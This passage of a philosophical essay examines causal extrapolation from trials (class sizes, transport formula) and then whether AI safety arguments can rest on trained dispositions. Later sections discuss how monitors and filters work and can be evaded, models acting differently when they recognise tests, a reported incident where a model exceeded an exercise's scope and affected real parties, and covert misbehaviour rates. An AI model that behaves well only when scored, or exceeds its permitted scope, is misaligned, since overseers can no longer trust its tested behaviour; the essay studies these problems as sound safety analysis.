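### Smaller classes in Tennessee and California

The evidence of an original effect is much better for class sizes. Tennessee's STAR trial, which began in 1985, randomly assigned about 11,600 pupils in 79 schools to classes of 13 to 17 or 22 to 25 during their first four years of school. Pupils in the small classes scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher in reading and mathematics, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

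In 1996, California offered its schools extra money to cut classes in the same grades from nearly 30 pupils to 20. Hardie and Cartwright say that the policy failed because the state introduced it so widely and quickly. Schools needed many more teachers at once, so they hired people with less training and experience. Within two years, the share of teachers in these grades without full credentials rose from about 2 per cent to more than 12 per cent. Schools also needed more classrooms, and took space from other activities that had helped pupils learn. The missing support factors were therefore enough good teachers and enough rooms.

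Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin found in 2009 that smaller classes raised scores in California when other things were equal, but that worse teaching cancelled some or all of the gain in some schools. It is therefore probably too strong to say that California's program failed. There was also less reason to expect the full effect seen in Tennessee, because California's new classes of 20 were closer in size to Tennessee's ordinary classes than to its small ones.

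A trial in 79 schools could not have revealed the shortage of teachers, because those schools could fill their extra posts without exhausting the state's supply. In California, the policy itself used up one of its support factors, the supply of teachers. Trials can miss this problem whenever a policy needs something scarce.

### What an average effect leaves out

Cartwright uses a simple equation to show how support factors affect the result of a trial. For each person, suppose that

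Y = a + bX + W,

where Y is the outcome, X is the policy, W is what other causes add, and a is the person's starting level. If X is 1 for people who receive the policy and 0 for everyone else, an ideal trial measures the average of b. It is tempting to treat b as a fixed number, like the strength of gravity, but its value for each person depends on that person's support factors.

Suppose a feeding programme raises a child's chance of reaching a healthy weight by 0.30 if the family has clean water and by 0.05 if it doesn't, because children without clean water are often ill and absorb less of their food. If half the families in the trial have clean water, the average effect is 0.175. No family in the trial experiences an effect of that size, and another place will have the same average only if it has the same mix of families or if different effects there happen to produce the same average.

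For this reason, Cartwright criticises official advice to look for successful trials in places "similar to yours". The advice doesn't specify which similarities matter. It can also be wasteful, because a planner should want a better mix than the trial had. She could get one by starting with families that already have clean water or by supplying it to the others.

### The transport formula

If researchers know how the effect varies with a support factor, they can adjust for a different mix. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results we want to use in New York, where people are older on average. If age affects how people respond, we can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

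P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

P stands for probabilities in the trial population and P* for those in the target population. The left side is the probability of outcome y in the target population if everyone there receives treatment x. On the right, z is the trait that differs between the populations, such as age or access to clean water. For each value of z, we multiply the probability of the outcome among trial participants with that value by the share of the target population with that value, then add the results. The treatment's effect in the target population is this total with the treatment minus the total without it.

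If 80 per cent of families in the target area have clean water, the predicted effect of the feeding programme is 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.25. If only 20 per cent have it, the predicted effect is 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.10. The predicted effect is two and a half times as large in the first case as in the second.

The calculation is easy, but it relies on four assumptions:

- Within each group, the treatment has the same effect in both places.
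- The trial included people from every group in the target population.
- Researchers know each group's share of the target population.
- The treatment doesn't change which group people belong to.

Pearl and Bareinboim express the first assumption with a diagram of causes and effects, with a square marker wherever the two populations might differ. If no marker points to the outcome, we are assuming that whatever produces the outcome works the same way in both populations. They stress that this assumption has to come from knowledge of the causes, because statistics from the two populations may not be enough to tell which formula is right.

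They illustrate the danger with a trial that records people's language skills but not their ages. Suppose age affects the response and language skill doesn't, but older people have better skills. If New Yorkers learn the language younger and the two cities have the same mix of ages, we should use the Los Angeles result unchanged. Weighting it by language skill would introduce an error, since people with equal skills in the two cities would differ in age. But if New Yorkers have better skills because they are older, the unchanged Los Angeles result is wrong and may need reweighting. Even then, weighting by language skill is not exact, because people with equal skills would still tend to be older in New York. We can't distinguish these cases using only data on language skills.

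### The extrapolator's circle

The first assumption is the hardest to justify. To know that clean water makes the same difference in the target area, we seem to need to know how the feeding programme works there, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need the trial from elsewhere. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the *extrapolator's circle* in his book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

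Steel's solution, which he calls *comparative process tracing*, is to compare the mechanisms in the two settings. Researchers first work out how the cause produces its effect in the setting they have studied. They then compare the two settings only at steps where the mechanisms are likely to differ. They can often skip early steps, because a difference there would show up later in the process.

One of his cases is aflatoxin, a poison from mould on nuts and grain, which causes liver cancer in rats at doses that do mice little harm. Toxicologists can decide which animal is the better guide to humans by comparing what happens in the liver, which turns aflatoxin into a compound that damages DNA. Mice have an enzyme that quickly disables this compound, while rats and humans have much less protection, so the rat is the better guide. Toxicologists can learn how well humans are protected by studying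 human liver cells, without first finding out how often aflatoxin gives people cancer.

*Models and mechanisms*, which concerns inferences from animals to humans, also recommends comparative process tracing. It argues that neither capacities nor mechanisms, as philosophers had used them, explain how we can extrapolate when the two settings differ and we know little about the target. Even if aflatoxin has a stable capacity to damage DNA, that doesn't settle whether a mouse or a rat is more like a human.

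The method would have helped in Bangladesh. White learned about the mother-in-law's role partly by reading anthropologists, so the planners could have discovered it before they spent anything on food. Hardie and Cartwright's example of security cameras in car parks shows why the mechanism matters. If cameras reduce theft by deterring thieves, a second town should make them easy to see. If they work by helping the police catch thieves in the act, the town should hide them and have officers nearby.

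Policies are harder to compare in this way than poisons, for two reasons. First, the process often doesn't exist in the target setting until the policy begins. Nobody could watch how Bangladeshi families shared the project's food before the project supplied any, so the planners would have needed a small pilot. Second, a policy may work through several routes. Cartwright imagines social workers who pressure fathers to attend parenting classes. The classes may teach the fathers to care for their children better, but where men find attending humiliating, it may make them more aggressive at home. Researchers who compared only how much the fathers learned would miss the aggression.

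### An interferer that nobody listed

Suppose that 80 per cent of families in the target area have clean water, so the transport formula predicts an effect of 0.25. But in half of the families with clean water, a relative gives the food to adults, which reduces the effect from 0.30 to 0.05. No family in the trial had such a relative. The true effect is then 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15, not 0.25.

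A bigger trial in the original place would not have exposed the error, because it would still have included no families of this kind. Even if someone warned the planners and they added the relative to z, the formula would require the programme's effect in families with such a relative. The trial has no data on those families, so the planners would need evidence from somewhere else.

They can still work out how much interference it would take to change their decision. If relatives divert the food in a fraction q of the families with clean water, the effect is 0.25 − 0.20q. If the programme is worth its cost only when the effect is at least 0.10, it remains worthwhile unless relatives divert the food in more than three-quarters of those families. A planner who knows the area may be able to judge this very unlikely, even if she can't estimate q.

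Statisticians have developed more general versions of this calculation. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) describes unmeasured differences in what modifies the effect as the most commonly discussed threat to generalising from trials. It uses a single number, Λ ≥ 1, to represent how much outcomes may shift between the two populations. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) also deals with variables that researchers have left out. Using these methods is more honest than assuming that nothing is missing, but researchers still need some idea of how large the shift is likely to be.

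### How well effects carry over in practice

One way to test whether an effect will appear in another setting is to use experiments that many teams have run in different places. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two large projects in which 65 sites repeated experiments in psychology and related fields. For each pair of sites, they used the result at one to predict the result at the other, adjusting for differences in traits such as age, gender, education, income and political views. They then calculated a range that should have contained the actual result 95 per cent of the time.

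The ranges contained the result less often than that. Adjusting for the measured traits didn't solve the problem and sometimes made the ranges less reliable, because the method underestimated the uncertainty that remained. Jin and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of welfare-to-work experiments, in which differences in measured traits explained less than 10 per cent of the differences between sites. These results are strong evidence against relying on the transport formula with only the usual demographic data, especially since the teams in the 680 studies were all trying to follow the same procedures.

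But researchers can also use the measured differences between two sites to estimate how wrong their prediction might be. Jin and colleagues expressed these differences in standard deviations and combined them into one number. For example, if the sites' average age and income differ by 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, the number is √((0.3² + 0.4²)/2), or about 0.35. They then measured the *unexplained* part of the difference in results on a similar scale and found that it was usually smaller than this number. Ranges based on this finding contained the second site's result about as often as they should have and were much narrower than ranges based on the worst case.

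Jin and colleagues suggest that this works because the sites differed through many small accidents, which affected measured and unmeasured traits alike. They warn that it may not work if the sites differ more systematically, for example because one team recruits students and another only middle-aged people. The difference between Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh in who controls the food was probably systematic. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) tries to allow for both kinds of difference by splitting the gap between two populations into a systematic part and a random part.

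The first places to try a policy often differ systematically from later ones because people choose where to start. In 2015, the economist Hunt Allcott examined 111 trials, covering 8.6 million American households, of a scheme that sent families letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Predictions based on the first 10 sites greatly overstated the effect at the next 101, even though they used detailed household data. One reason was that energy companies in areas with more environmentalists had adopted the scheme earlier, and their customers responded more strongly. Governments should therefore expect a policy's first results to be better than its later ones unless the early sites were chosen at random.

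### What would justify copying the policy

Despite these results, Deaton and Cartwright (2018) argue in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that trials can contribute to useful predictions about other settings as part of a larger body of research into *why* things work. They think it is a mistake to demand that a trial have "external validity", because no trial can guarantee by itself that its result will hold elsewhere.

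Some respondents agreed, and complained that researchers often follow a rigorous comparison with a speculative story about its general importance, as if the rigour of the trial extended to the story. Pearl welcomed the criticism of relying on trials alone but was puzzled that Deaton and Cartwright made so little use of formal methods for combining trials with other knowledge. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because we can use the transport formula to apply knowledge about support factors, and we get that knowledge from the kind of research Deaton and Cartwright recommend.

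A capacity realist and a Humean would justify copying a policy in different terms, but both can accept Pearl and Bareinboim's assumption that the treatment has the same effect within each group. The realist will say this assumption is true because the same capacity operates wherever the support factors are present. The Humean will treat it as a regularity that holds in both populations, for example that children who eat more of the right food gain weight.

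The realist and the Humean can both account for the possibility that smaller classes in California helped pupils even in schools whose scores did not rise. The realist can say that the benefit was real but weaker teaching cancelled it, which can seem to give her an advantage. The Humean can say that pupils in smaller classes do better than pupils in larger ones with equally good teachers. Both claims lead to the same test, a comparison of classes of different sizes whose teachers are equally good.

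Believing in capacities also doesn't make it safe to apply results in new settings with less evidence. Cartwright thinks that the causal principles behind most policies are local, because they depend on particular social arrangements, and fragile, because a policy can disturb those arrangements. She compares societies to three toasters she saw on sale, which do the same job but probably have different parts inside. Galileo could measure the strength of gravity with balls on a slope, and a century later Euler could use that value to calculate the paths of cannonballs. Some economists hope to measure something similarly stable when they study how bicycle messengers in Zurich or vendors at baseball stadiums respond to higher pay. Cartwright replies that a study can measure a stable quantity if there is one, but that it takes a well-supported theory to show that there is one.

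The realist and the Humean are most likely to differ when nobody understands the mechanism, as with the dust that harms workers' lungs. A realist who sees a policy succeed in several very different places may infer that it has a stable capacity and expect it to contribute in the next place too. A Humean could rely on the record itself, using a pattern like the one Jin and colleagues found without asking what explains it. Neither inference is safe if the next place differs in a way that none of the earlier ones did.

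Realists and Humeans who understand the mechanism behind an effect should mostly want the same evidence about whether it will appear elsewhere. Cartwright discusses a trial in 75 Kenyan primary schools in which treating children for intestinal worms improved attendance. The schools were near Lake Victoria, in an area with some of the country's highest infection rates, and the trial helped persuade governments to expand treatment across 26 countries. A realist may say that the drug has the capacity to kill worms everywhere, and a Humean may say that it regularly kills them. Both need to find out how many children in another country have worms before predicting how much attendance will improve there.

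## Whether a safety argument can rest on a disposition that someone can block

Many safety arguments rely on a disposition, such as a lock's disposition to stay shut or a reactor's disposition to stop when it overheats. How far we can trust the disposition depends partly on whether interference is accidental or comes from someone who wants the disposition to fail. The mothers-in-law who controlled the food in Bangladesh were not trying to make the nutrition project fail, but a burglar looks for the conditions in which a lock will fail.

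### A reactor that shut itself down

EBR-II was a research reactor in Idaho that used metal fuel and liquid sodium coolant and produced up to 62.5 megawatts of heat. On 3 April 1986, three weeks before the Chernobyl disaster, its operators twice ran it at full power and then cut off its cooling, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1987) describe two tests of the EBR-II reactor in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*. In the first, they bypassed the circuits that would normally have dropped control rods into the core when the sodium stopped flowing, then switched off the pumps. Sumner and Wei (2012), in *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests*, report that temperatures rose briefly to a high but acceptable level, and that the reactor then shut itself down. As the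 core got hotter it expanded, so more neutrons escaped without splitting an atom, and the chain reaction died away. In the second test, the operators kept the pumps running but stopped the sodium from passing heat to the steam generators. The reactor shut itself down again, without damage.

Reactor engineers measure what pushes a chain reaction up or down in units called dollars. When EBR-II's power falls from full to zero, the core cools relative to the incoming sodium, which pushes the reaction up by 0.30 dollars. Each degree Fahrenheit of warming in the incoming sodium pushes it down by 0.004 dollars. In the second shutdown, the incoming sodium therefore had to warm by 0.30/0.004 = 75 degrees Fahrenheit, or about 42 degrees Celsius, to bring the power to zero.

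The team ran 19 loss-of-flow tests over about a year, starting at 17 per cent power, and compared each result with its predictions. It also learned how much the temperature of the fuel's metal casing depends on how quickly the pumps stop. From full power, the highest casing temperature it predicted, allowing for uncertainty, was 672 °C if the pumps took 300 seconds to stop and 802 °C if they took 95.

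While planning the tests, the team found that if a control rod moved out of the core while the pumps were stopping, it could easily overpower the effect of the expansion and defeat the shutdown. They therefore switched off the motors that move the rods, but kept a separate circuit that would drop the rods if the core became too hot. Switching off the motors removed a known mask of the reactor's disposition to shut itself down. That was a reasonable way to find out what happens when pumps fail, because a pump failure and a rod failure are unlikely to coincide by accident. However, someone who wanted to damage the reactor could cause both deliberately.

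### What changes when an opponent chooses the case

Suppose a safeguard fails in 1 case in 1,000 and the cases arise at random. The chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent cases is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If engineers reduce the failure rate to 1 in a million, that chance drops to about 0.1 per cent. But an opponent who knows which case fails will succeed at the first attempt against either version. Against such an opponent, the improvement helps only if it makes the failing case harder to find. A safety argument about opponents therefore needs more than the high proportion of safe cases that makes a vase count as sturdy.

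Partial knowledge helps an opponent too. An opponent who can narrow the 1,000 cases down to 50 that include the failing one needs about 25 attempts on average to find it.

The reason the safeguard fails once in 1,000 times also matters. If every attempt has the same small chance of success, as in a lottery, knowing more about the safeguard doesn't help, and the opponent still needs about 1,000 attempts on average. If failure depends on the case, as with the concrete block that breaks only when it lands on one corner, the opponent only has to find that case. A failure rate alone doesn't distinguish the two, but testers can do so by repeating the cases that failed, because failures that depend on the case will happen again.

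Combining safeguards raises a similar problem. If two safeguards fail independently, each in 1 case in 1,000, both fail together in only 1 in a million. But if they share a weakness, both may fail in the same 1 case in 1,000, and an opponent will look for that case.

Anyone who claims that a system is safe against opponents must therefore give more than a proportion. They can specify which interferers the claim covers or how powerful an opponent they assume. Alternatively, engineers can remove whatever makes the system dangerous, or set up a way to detect interference in time to stop it.

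### Listing the interferers

Philosophers who tried to define "poisonous" by listing antidotes could never be sure the list was complete. Engineers who list the ways a system could fail have the same problem, and an opponent has a reason to look for whatever they left out.

A mathematical proof may seem to avoid this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that developers aim to prove an AI system safe instead of only testing it. The proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a specification of which outcomes count as safe; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Such a proof can rule out unsafe outcomes in every case the model covers.

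But the proof covers only what is in the model. Suppose engineers had described EBR-II's pumps, sodium and expanding core but left out the motors that move the control rods. They could then have proved, without any error, that the reactor always shuts itself down when the pumps stop, even though this is false of the real reactor.

Engineers can sometimes avoid listing interferers by limiting their combined effect. Just as Hempel's astronomer specified only the total force on a planet, a model of the reactor could allow for any upward push on the chain reaction up to a certain size, whatever its cause. This works well when all interference acts through one quantity that engineers can measure. It is much harder to see what that quantity would be for an AI system that writes emails, because whether an email does harm depends on who receives it and why.

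Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, support a version of this approach, in which fixed rules outside an AI model make forbidden actions unavailable to it. They accept that another component must still judge whether an action falls under a rule, for example whether a message discloses private information. That component has to learn from examples, so it will make mistakes. They expect these mistakes to be haphazard, because the component has no task of its own that errors would serve, but they grant that a capable system could look for the component's blind spots.

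A safety argument can also state the completeness of the list as a separate claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the risks from the company's Claude AI models, sets out eight main claims about models acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. The seventh is that "threat modeling is sufficient", where threat modeling means working out how serious harm could come about. Stating this separately is good practice, because a critic who thinks of a missing pathway knows which claim it counts against.

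### Limiting the opponent

Safe makers don't claim that nobody can ever open their safes without the combination. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, gives a safe the rating TL-30 if testers with a specified set of tools fail to get through its door in 30 minutes of working time. The testers can choose where to work on the door, so the rating covers an opponent who looks for the weakest point. It doesn't cover an opponent with an hour or with better tools, but a shop whose guards arrive within 20 minutes may not need that extra protection.

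Cryptographers make this kind of claim precise. They may call a scheme secure if no opponent who takes at most *t* steps can break it with a probability greater than *ε*. They assume that he knows everything about the scheme except the secret key, which the user picks at random. Because the key is random, finding the scheme's weak point is again a matter of chance. One key in 2¹²⁸ will open the message, but the opponent has no way of knowing which. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

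That calculation assumes that he has no better method than guessing. Nobody has proved this for most schemes in use, so cryptographers estimate a scheme's strength from the best attack anyone has found. For certain schemes, they have proved that breaking the scheme is at least as hard as solving some mathematical problem, but this helps only if the problem is hard. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) criticises a well-known proof from 2012 which assumes that certain problems about "ideal lattices", regular grids of points with extra algebraic structure, are hard. It argues that no expert today would advocate relying on that assumption. This is one side of a continuing dispute, but as with the reactor, the proof establishes its conclusion only if its assumptions are true.

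New research can lower the estimates sharply. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that no production system used. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an AI model developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours. The estimated work needed to recover a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, that would take less than five minutes instead of almost 600 years. For HAWK-512, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, a more than four-trillion-fold reduction, but recovering a key is still far out of reach.

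HAWK had been open to this attack ever since its designers published it, so breaking HAWK-256 never required 2⁶⁴ steps. The scheme had stayed the same, but what an opponent could know had changed. A claim about a limited opponent is partly a forecast of what that opponent could know.

In November 2026, Anthropic published results on cryptographic schemes already in wide use. They included a new quantum method for solving problems about module lattices, the structured lattices behind several post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that at the sizes people use, the new attack takes vastly more work than the best earlier attacks, which already take far too much for anyone to carry out. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum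 operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard versions.

The finding matters because of how the work of an attack grows with the size of the lattice. Suppose, to simplify, that an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes n raised to the power log₂ n. At n = 256 these are 2²⁵⁶ and 2⁶⁴. If we double n to make the scheme safer, the old attack needs 2⁵¹² steps but the new one needs only 2⁸¹, so the extra size adds much less protection than we thought. The real attack has enormous overhead, so it is no use at n = 256. The standards keep n at 256 and add more components to reach higher security levels, so the comparison doesn't apply to them directly.

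CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon and considers it an open question whether improvements will make the standards easier to break. It recommends using the highest security level that each application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that schemes can be replaced quickly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a hurried change is more likely than the attack to expose their data. But he thinks cryptographers should reassess the strength of the keys. NIST (2026), the American agency that sets the standards, says it remains confident in them but calls it urgent to re-evaluate projections. That same week, Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that American officials had warned that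 AI companies had made discoveries affecting some other cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

This is a fairly encouraging example of how a claim about a limited opponent should work. The experts could calculate how much margin was left, and they knew which further discovery would use it up. The search also supported some schemes, since a failed attack is good evidence when the attacker was capable and tried hard. Anthropic found no better attack on *unstructured* lattices, and CIRG counts that as meaningful support for them.

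Few claims about AI safeguards are as exact. A company may report that skilled testers spent 100 hours trying to make a model give dangerous instructions and failed, but it can't calculate whether they would succeed with 1,000 hours or a cleverer method.

### Removing the causal basis

A poisonous berry with an indigestible skin is safe until somebody peels it. If the berry had no poison in it, peeling it would expose none. In the same way, removing the causal basis of a dangerous disposition protects against anything that could unmask it, including things nobody has thought of.

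AI models have usually learned dangerous facts before developers train them to refuse dangerous requests. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can retrain a copy, which can undo the refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried instead to stop models from learning dangerous facts. They used biology as their example and measured the models' knowledge with harmless questions on related topics.

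They filtered the training text in two stages. A program first flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of suspect terms, which left over 90 per cent of documents untouched. A small AI classifier could then select which of the flagged documents to remove. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on text filtered to different degrees. On questions that required supplying an answer rather than recognising one, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities did not suffer.

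O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models on relevant scientific text. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, or fragments of words. Earlier safeguards had failed after at most several hundred steps.

A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's processing of harmful material, worked about as well as filtering in ordinary tests. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers retrained the model on general text unrelated to biology. The same retraining did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. This fits the idea that circuit breaking masks knowledge that the model still has. A company might remove the mask by accident when adapting the model to its own documents.

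But the disposition was "removed" only in a limited sense here too. The filtered models could use dangerous information well when it was supplied with the question, so the disposition to give a harmful answer can still belong to the model and a library together. Circuit breaking prevented this better, and the two safeguards were stronger together, but no defence in the study withstood every attack. The retraining result also depends on the attacker having limited resources. The 300 million tokens were about 1/1,800 of the models' original training text, and someone with enough text and computing power could presumably teach any model the missing facts. The models were also small, and the researchers had not tried to make them competitive with the best of that size.

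O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false statements about biology to the training text, hoping that these would protect the model even better than ignorance. But the false statements often improved the model's performance on the dangerous topics, perhaps because it learned the vocabulary and could guess better.

Filtering is also most promising for dangers that depend on specialised facts. It is much less clear what to remove to prevent a model from deceiving its developers, because deception requires the same knowledge of people that makes a model useful.

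Sometimes a dangerous ability is missing because nobody has built it yet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of their training or safeguards. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight because they relied only on the company's internal report, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

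Limited capability is a good reason, perhaps the best available, to call a model safe today, because a model can't use an ability it lacks. But unlike a filter, the limit is not something the developer intends to preserve. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows how such a claim can lapse. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, yet found it plausible that the same models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. An argument from limited capability therefore needs an expiry date, or at least a test repeated for every new model.

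### Detecting the interference

A fourth approach accepts that an opponent may get through and tries to notice him first. This changes the arithmetic considerably. Suppose that a safeguard fails in 1 attempt in 1,000, at random, and that an opponent can keep trying. He will almost certainly succeed in the end. Now suppose that each failed attempt has a 5 per cent chance of alerting the defender, who then locks him out for good. His chance of succeeding before that happens is

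0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05),

or about 2 per cent. Even a poor alarm helps a great deal against someone who has to search. It does nothing against someone who already knows the failing case, because he never makes a failed attempt.

The alarm also has to sound in time to prevent or undo the harm. Anthropic's report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and distinguishes monitoring that reviews a model's actions afterwards from measures that block an action in advance. Reviewing the records a day later may be soon enough to undo a bad software change, but it is too late if somebody has already published a secret. Examples left out of the public version of the report led Jurkovic and colleagues to suspect that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

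A developer may also be tempted to use what the monitor catches for further training. Baum and colleagues point out that this removes the bad behaviour the monitor can detect and leaves the rest, so after several rounds a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it was at the start.

### What tested behaviour can establish

All four approaches can protect against a person who attacks an AI system from outside, but the system itself may also be the opponent. If a model has a dangerous disposition and can tell when showing it would be to its disadvantage, it resembles the sorcerer who protects his glass only when someone is about to hit it. It may act differently when it recognises a test. Two philosophical papers from September 2026 discuss what we can then learn about a model's dispositions from how it behaves in tests.

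Baum and colleagues compare two possible models. One never discloses private messages. The other never discloses them where its behaviour might affect its training or release, but sometimes discloses them elsewhere if that helps it finish a task. Training can respond only to behaviour that somebody or something has scored. By hypothesis the two models behave identically in all those cases, so they get identical scores and training doesn't favour the first over the second. Secret tests don't solve the problem, because they are scored too. Baum and colleagues conclude that evidence from scored behaviour can't certify that a model will comply everywhere.

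Taken alone, this argument would prove too much, because it would also apply to reactors. No recorded test could distinguish a reactor that always shuts itself down from one that does so only when recorded. We ignore the second possibility because the expansion of hot metal doesn't depend on whether anyone records it. Baum and colleagues recognise this, and say that their logical point becomes a safety problem only with two further assumptions: that models sometimes work where nobody scores them, and that they can tell these occasions from others better than chance. The first is plainly true of models that work for hours on their own. The second is a factual question about each model, and the safety problem depends mostly on it.

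The argument also doesn't show that the second kind of model is likely. Baum and colleagues note that a preference for simple solutions would favour the model that always complies, while a tendency to reuse existing skills would favour the other, and they take no position on which is more likely. Their conclusion is only about what the evidence can establish, and it seems right.

A recent case shows the difficulty in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a computer-security exercise with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts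 to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the company and the institute disagree about whether this improvement came from better training or from the models recognising that they were being tested. Either explanation fits the improvement, but only the first gives us much reason to expect better behaviour outside tests.

The other paper, *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026), starts from Aristotle's distinction between a virtuous person and one who acts well against his inclinations. The two may act alike today but differ under pressure. Similarly, a model may refuse a request because it represents the reason for refusing, or because the request resembles others that earned a bad score. To tell such cases apart, Zare suggests disturbing a model's internal states for some time, stopping, and seeing whether its behaviour recovers in situations that don't repeat the original instructions.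 Researchers would do the same to a second model that behaved equally well beforehand but for a different reason, such as following a written instruction. If both recover in the same way, the test has failed to tell them apart. If only one recovers, researchers still have to judge whether the behaviour it returns to is good, since a bad disposition can be just as stable.

The comparison with a second model is the valuable part, because a recovery would be hard to interpret without it. But researchers are again observing the test, and Baum and colleagues would ask how anyone knows what a pattern of recovery means for unobserved behaviour. Researchers can calibrate the method on models in which they have planted a hidden disposition, but they must then assume that dispositions which arise on their own look similar inside the model.

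### The case for relying on dispositions

Baum and colleagues conclude that, for the most important prohibitions, developers should make the forbidden action impossible instead of training a model not to choose it. An AI system that has no access to private messages can't disclose them, whatever it is disposed to do. This seems clearly better where it is feasible, but safety still depends on the barrier's disposition to hold. A program that controls access can have faults, and the people who maintain it can make mistakes or take bribes. The advantage is that the barrier's disposition is easier to examine, and the barrier doesn't search for ways around the prohibition.

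There are also cases that no barrier can cover. Software can't enforce a rule against misleading people by blocking a list of actions, because the same sentence may mislead one listener and inform another. Baum and colleagues accept that something like a good disposition may be unavoidable in such cases. This is a large concession, since much of what people want from an AI system, including honest advice, can't be guaranteed by a barrier.

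A good disposition can also protect against causes that nobody listed. A broken pump, a stuck valve or a fault in the steam plant could each have trapped EBR-II's heat, but the team needed only one worst-case test for all of them, because each would warm the sodium and the warm sodium would stop the reaction. Similarly, a model with a settled disposition not to help with weapons would refuse a request that its developers had never imagined and that a list of banned requests would miss, and any intelligence it had would help it recognize such requests.

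We rely on the dispositions of people who could get away with harm, such as surgeons and pilots. Baum and colleagues reply that people have a stake in their reputations and careers, and that we can sometimes read their characters, while a model loses nothing comparable when a company replaces it. These differences weaken the analogy between people and models, but they don't show that trained dispositions are worthless. Baum and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which training reduced the rate of covert misbehaviour in OpenAI's model o3 from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent, across 26 kinds of test unlike those in the training. Some of that drop may have occurred because o3 recognised that it was being tested, but if even half of it is real, the training prevents a great deal of harm.

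A disposition that someone can block is not enough to support a safety argument by itself. At a failure rate of 0.4 per cent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent cases is about 98 per cent. A trained disposition can make failures rare, which leaves fewer for barriers and monitors to catch. The argument can include it for that purpose as long as the other safeguards don't fail in the same cases.

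### What would settle the matter

Much of the disagreement about a particular system would disappear if the developer stated exactly which harm the disposition is supposed to prevent and which opponents it should withstand, including how much time, knowledge and access they have. "This model is safe" is too vague to refute, but others can try to disprove a claim such as "Experts with full access to the weights and this much computing power will not recover this knowledge."

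Independent experts would then have to try to defeat the safeguard and publish their failures as well as their successes. CIRG asks AI companies to do this for cryptography by reporting what they attempted, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Without knowing the effort, nobody can tell a strong safeguard from one that few people have examined. For AI safeguards, this information could be shared only with regulators and trusted evaluators where publishing it would help attackers.

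No number of failed attacks would answer Baum and colleagues' doubt about unobserved behaviour. To answer it, researchers need to understand why an AI model behaves as it does well enough to predict what it will do in conditions they haven't tried. The EBR-II team had this kind of understanding of its reactor. It changed the flow of sodium by 30 per cent, measured how the power responded, and used the results to improve a reactor model that correctly predicted what would happen when the flow stopped altogether. The team could reasonably extrapolate from small disturbances to a large one because it knew how heat, expansion and neutrons are connected. If researchers could predict from an AI model's internal workings how it will behave after a new kind of disturbance, and were right many times in models with different training, a safety argument could give the model's dispositions much more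 weight. Researchers would still have to look for whatever could overpower those dispositions, as the EBR-II team did when it found the problem with the control rods.
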